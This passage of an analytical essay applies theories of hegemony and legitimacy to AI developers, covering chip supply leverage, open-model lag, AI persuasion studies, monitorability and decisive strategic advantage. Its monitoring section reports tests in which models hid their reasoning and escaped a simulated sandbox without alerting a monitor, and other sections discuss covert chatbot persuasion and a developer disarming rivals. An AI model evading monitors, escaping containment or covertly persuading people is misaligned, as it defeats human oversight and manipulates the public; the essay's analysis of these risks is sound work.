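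It matters which of these changes comes first. Suppose willing foreign cooperation is worth V a year to the leader, and that sharing enough control to win it costs 20. Forced cooperation is worth only 70% as much and costs something to enforce. With invented numbers, the leader's yearly gain is:

| Value of willing cooperation (V) | Cost of enforcement | Gain from sharing control | Gain from using force |
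|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 80 | 20 |
| 100 | 5 | 80 | 65 |
| 40 | 5 | 20 | 23 |
| 10 | 5 | −10 | 2 |

Cheap surveillance alone does not change the leader's choice. The leader turns to force only when foreigners also have less to offer, which in this example means V below 50. In the last row, the leader gains almost nothing either way and might ignore foreigners, which is one of the options Ikenberry described for the winners of wars.

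For now, every AI developer depends on some foreign suppliers. In *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) notes that a few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips. A handful of suppliers make the special memory those chips need and the machines that print their circuits. Taiwan has the most important factories, and the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced printing machines. New ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature. People who expect very rapid progress think AI could shorten that time by helping to design and produce chips, but somebody would still have to build the factories.

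This dependence protects only the countries that have something to withhold. A leader could treat Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan carefully and ignore a health ministry in a country that makes no chips. Even the suppliers have less leverage than their position suggests, because they use American technology and Washington can restrict what they make with it, as the Huawei case showed.

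Electricity and customers give other countries less leverage over the leading developer. A country with spare power gains some by hosting the developer's data centres, but many countries can make the same offer. Foreign customers help to pay for the next model, but the developer could do without them if its own government paid instead, or if AI made the home economy rich enough.

The prediction that a leader will make concessions to gain acceptance therefore holds for countries in the chip supply chain but is weaker for other countries. Researchers could test this by comparing the access terms that American developers and officials offer to chip suppliers with those they offer to similar countries that make no chips. If American factories produce a larger share of advanced chips, the suppliers' terms should get worse. If they don't, something other than its need for suppliers explains the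 leader's restraint.

### Whether others have time to respond

Waltz expected states to balance against a dominant power but did not say when, so his theory is consistent with the years Europe needed to replace American uranium enrichment and rocket launches. AI competitors are much quicker. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that China's leading models, which include the best open-weight ones, trail the American ones by three to eight months.

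A lag in months means more when the leaders are moving faster. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* cites findings by Britain's AI Security Institute on how long a cybersecurity task AI can complete alone, a length that used to double every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models released since then have improved faster still. If the length doubles every d months, a developer that is L months behind has a model that can manage tasks shorter than the leader's by a factor of

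2^(L/d).

| Lag behind the leader | Doubling every 8 months | Every 5 months | Every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| 8 months | 2.0 | 3.0 | 6.3 |

The three-month column is a guess at what "faster still" could mean. Even if open-weight developers stayed exactly six months behind, the gap in ability could more than double. A ministry that has to defend its hospitals against hackers would notice the difference, while one that uses AI to write letters hardly would.

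An open model's lag behind public models also understates its lag behind the models developers use internally. On 30 November the institute's leaders sent a letter to Burnham, the prime minister. According to a summary in the business magazine Inc. Russia, the letter said that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some of them. Suppose an open model is six months behind the best public one, which its developer used internally for three months before release. The true lag is then nine months. With a doubling time of five months, the factor rises from 2.3 to about 3.5.

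Other facts favour the followers. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls to between a third and a sixtieth each year, so a country would need far less to match today's best model a year from now. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it. Many governments could therefore copy last year's leading model, even though they could not overtake this year's.

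These figures are bad news for a government that plans to balance as Europe did with uranium. If the five-month doubling continued, there would be twelve doublings during a five-year programme, and the leaders' models would then handle tasks about 4,000 times as long as today's. The trend is unlikely to run that far, but even a few doublings would make the programme's original target useless. Building a national rival from scratch would be too slow unless the leaders slowed down.

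A government can instead download an open model and keep it ready, which takes days. The view that dominance provokes resistance still holds if keeping such a backup counts as resistance, although most countries would be relying on one great power to protect them from the other. Two useful measures are the number of months between a closed model's release and the first open-weight model that matches it on the same tests, and the gap in ability between closed and open models during that wait. If the wait stays at a few months but the gap keeps growing, open models will remain a good backup for routine work but become a poor one for security.

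### Approval won by the system itself

Nye's theory depends on people judging a foreign country for themselves, and Buchanan and Keohane's standard depends on governments consenting freely. Unlike a film or a satellite, an AI assistant is something people consult while making up their minds, so a supplier could use a persuasive enough assistant to win approval for itself.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared the persuasiveness of AI with that of skilled human persuaders. They ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated their agreement again. A comparison group talked to a chatbot about a non-political topic. The human persuaders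 could win cash prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters among them included four world champions.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | Further points for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back after about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

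The AI's advantage came from volume. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made it write short messages at human speed, it did as well as the coached debaters. Without those limits, it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Whether a persuader's claims were false had almost no relation to whether participants felt that it had lied or made things up.

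When the researchers asked participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

These people had also agreed to sit through an argument, which few chatbot users do. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to ordinary use by giving 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the open conversation moved it by 21. Velez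 and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an open argument.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and finds no evidence that AI persuasion works outside studies, even though every political campaign and intelligence agency could use it. A supplier that tried to persuade a foreign public this way would therefore probably have little success. Users seldom ask chatbots who should control their country's AI, so a covert campaign would have few openings. But a shift of one or two percentage points could decide a close referendum, and none of these researchers asked a chatbot to argue for the company that made it.

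If a company's product led most people in a country it supplies to believe that the company had every right to set the rules, the company would be legitimate by Hurd's definition. Beetham would not accept this, because a justification is circular if it rests on beliefs that the company's own product created.

A less strict answer would depend on how the system persuaded people. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A minister who changes her mind after reading good evidence in a model's answer has not lost her independence. The distinction is harder to apply to someone who receives 37 claims in fifteen minutes and cannot tell which are false, because they are free to inspect the reasons but don't have time to do so.

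One practical test of legitimacy is whether approval survives when people learn how the supplier obtained it. In the experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), some participants saw a card before the chat saying that the chatbot meant to persuade them and showing its exact instructions. The card reduced persuasion by an estimated 2 points or more on each of the 60 British policy issues tested. A plain label had little effect. If people who had praised a foreign supplier changed their minds after seeing such a card, their praise would be weak evidence of legitimacy. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) ask a related question that most persuasion researchers have left aside, whether people in the United States and Britain regard AI-run political outreach as legitimate.

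Officials are a more likely target than the public. A civil servant recommending whether to renew the contract may well ask the supplier's model to compare the bids, and AI persuaded people best in long, fact-filled conversations like that. The supplier would not have to instruct the model to favour its bid. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies gain influence just by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even when everyone has equal access.

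A ministry could easily check whether AI models favor their own makers by giving the same bids to models from three competing suppliers. It could then swap the names on the bids to see whether any preference follows the name or the quality of the offer. Until somebody finds a consistent bias, the view that a supplier has to attract acceptance holds, because people's opinions of a supplier still seem to be mostly their own. Surveys of those opinions will become less informative as more people form them with an AI system's help.

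### What inspectors can still see

A ministry can base its trust in a supplier on evidence only if somebody can observe what the supplier's system does. The usual method is to have one AI system review another's actions and the text in which it plans them. The AI Security Institute warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say in the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of them are weakening faster than the institute expected.

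One reason is that models now need to write down less of their reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. Earlier models managed problems of about six minutes at most. Recent models are also better at leaving a particular subject out of their written reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute did not measure how often models do this without instructions.

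In another test, the researchers told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. A newer model, whose maker the institute did not name, reached 32%. These conditions made monitoring difficult. The institute tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards. The model refused in 64% of the rounds, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all rounds. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

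Trust can depend on how likely cheating is to be discovered. In the earlier example, the supplier tempted to keep patients' records behaved well as long as the chance of discovery was at least 42%. If monitoring became more difficult and that chance fell from 60% to 30%, the supplier would cheat unless the penalty rose from 48 to about 67. Regulators can therefore make up for worse monitoring with larger fines, up to a point.

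They would also have more than one chance to catch a supplier that cheated repeatedly. If each breach had a 45% chance of going unnoticed, the chance of missing all of ten breaches would be about 1 in 3,000. This assumes the breaches are independent, but a system that found a reliable way past a monitor would presumably use it again.

The ministry must also worry about breaches the supplier does not know about, such as the one in Australia's Medicare portal, which OpenAI took weeks to record. An honest company cannot promise that its system will behave if it cannot see what the system is doing. Reuters' *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes a statement in the institute's letter that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much stronger systems.

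Every view that relies on good conduct is weaker when conduct is harder to monitor. A supplier gets less credit for behaving well if customers cannot see it, and a seat on an oversight board is less useful if the board receives poor information. Harder monitoring does not help the power view much either, because customers who cannot tell whether a system is safe may assume it is not. It does strengthen Pettit's view, since he never thought a record of good behaviour was enough.

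Inspectors could track the problem by having a test system break the rules in known ways, without telling the people who run the monitors, and publishing the share of breaches the monitors caught. If that share fell with each generation of models and ministries still signed contracts, their acceptance would rest on something other than evidence of good conduct.

### When rivals might not survive

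In every theory of hegemony, the leader has to deal with other states. A leader with a decisive strategic advantage would not have to, because it could impose its wishes on them indefinitely. A capability lead gives its holder such an advantage only if the holder turns it into military superiority and prevents others from recovering.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument of those who expect one developer to pull far ahead. Once AI systems do most of the work of AI research, progress will depend on how good a developer's systems are, so a small lead will grow until nobody can catch up. The leader will use its systems to invent new weapons and defences, and eventually it will be able to disarm its opponents easily or threaten to do so. It could then make its position permanent by shutting down every other AI programme.

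The first step looks less speculative than it did a year ago. According to Inc. Russia's summary of the British letter, Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26% of Anthropic's research tasks in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The institute also warned that shortages of computing power and training data could slow progress, and that models still struggle to interpret ambiguous results.

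But faster research does not by itself make a lead grow. Suppose two developers have systems with abilities of 120 and 100, and both double their ability every year. After three years they have 960 and 800. The gap in points has grown from 20 to 160, yet the second developer is still

12 × log₂(960 / 800) ≈ 3.2 months

behind, just as it was at the start. For the delay to lengthen, the leader has to grow at a faster *rate*. If it grew by 120% a year while the follower grew by 100%, it would reach about 1,278 after three years, and the follower would be about eight months behind. Amadori and colleagues describe an advantage that widens at an ever faster pace, and that requires better systems to improve proportionally faster than slightly worse ones. This may turn out to be true, but the growing share of research that AI does at Anthropic is not evidence for it, because competitors can automate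 their research too.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, identify two conditions for a decisive military advantage. The leap in military ability has to be extremely fast, because rivals can keep up with gradual progress by running their own projects. The leader also has to be able to defeat its rivals' nuclear deterrents. If it became clear early that a project would meet both conditions, other states could attack it before it finished.

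Nuclear retaliation is the strongest argument against a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues list ways in which AI might overcome it, such as sensors that find submarines, systems that locate mobile missile launchers, and much better missile defence. The standard these would have to meet is very high. Suppose a rival has 300 warheads and the leader can destroy or intercept each one with 99% reliability. On average three would still get through, and the chance that none did would be

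0.99^300 ≈ 5%.

If failures are independent, the leader would need about 99.97% reliability against each of the rival's warheads to have a 90% chance of stopping them all, in a war it could never rehearse. A cyberattack that disabled the rival's whole command system would avoid this problem, but the leader would have to be sure in advance that it would work. Patell and Guest note that the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to below a disastrous level, and they cite the scholar Coates, who thinks the technical conditions make a decisive advantage unlikely.

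The health ministry's country probably has no nuclear weapons, so this argument does not protect it. Hendrycks and colleagues separate a "strategic monopoly", which would upset the nuclear balance, from "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue its adversaries without upsetting that balance. One of their examples of subnuclear dominance is a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. Nuclear weapons might protect China and Russia, but the leader could still switch off the power grid of almost any other country. That would already give it something close to a decisive advantage over most governments.

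The theories fail in different ways if either kind of dominance arrives. Ikenberry's bargain fails because a leader gives up control only if it expects to be weaker later. Balancing fails because other states have nothing left to balance with. The power view would seem to be right, but only trivially, because a ministry that has no alternative and cannot refuse is not really deciding anything, and the cut-off threshold no longer means much. Soft power might survive if the leader's own voters or officials cared what foreigners thought. Katzke and Futerman doubt that such voters would still be in charge, because the people who controlled a system powerful enough to dominate other states could also use it at home. The courts that sided with Anthropic against the Pentagon could not stop them.

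Governments can react before this happens. In an earlier example, countries stopped trying to match the leader once its lead passed ten months, because catching up cost too much. If they thought a ten-month lead would become permanent, giving up would look far worse, and sabotage costs less than building a rival. Resistance could then be strongest just before the lead became decisive, when Brooks and Wohlforth would expect it to fade. Fear of a permanent lead would be enough to provoke it, since Patell and Guest think rivals might take extreme action even against a threat that turned out to be technically impossible.

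One precedent supports the more relaxed view. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use it to stop the Soviet programme, although the philosopher Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, suggested doing so. In the early 1960s American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme and again held back. Both times the United States passed up a brief opportunity to make its advantage permanent. But the attempt would have risked an enormous war, and the leading developer's government might think that AI had removed that risk.

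The best early sign would be the second-best developer falling more months behind with each new model, which would mean the lead was reinforcing itself. Another sign would be nuclear states building more warheads, hiding them better or moving them more often, as a government would if it feared for its deterrent.

A third is whether the leader still sells its best system. Developers need customers as long as they need money and support, so one that refused to sell its strongest model abroad, even to a trustworthy ally at any price, would have stopped needing them. Fear of misuse is enough to explain why foreigners have waited so long for Mythos, so those waits are not evidence that its developer has reached that point. Better evidence would be an ally with secure facilities, a good record and plenty of money that still could not buy access.
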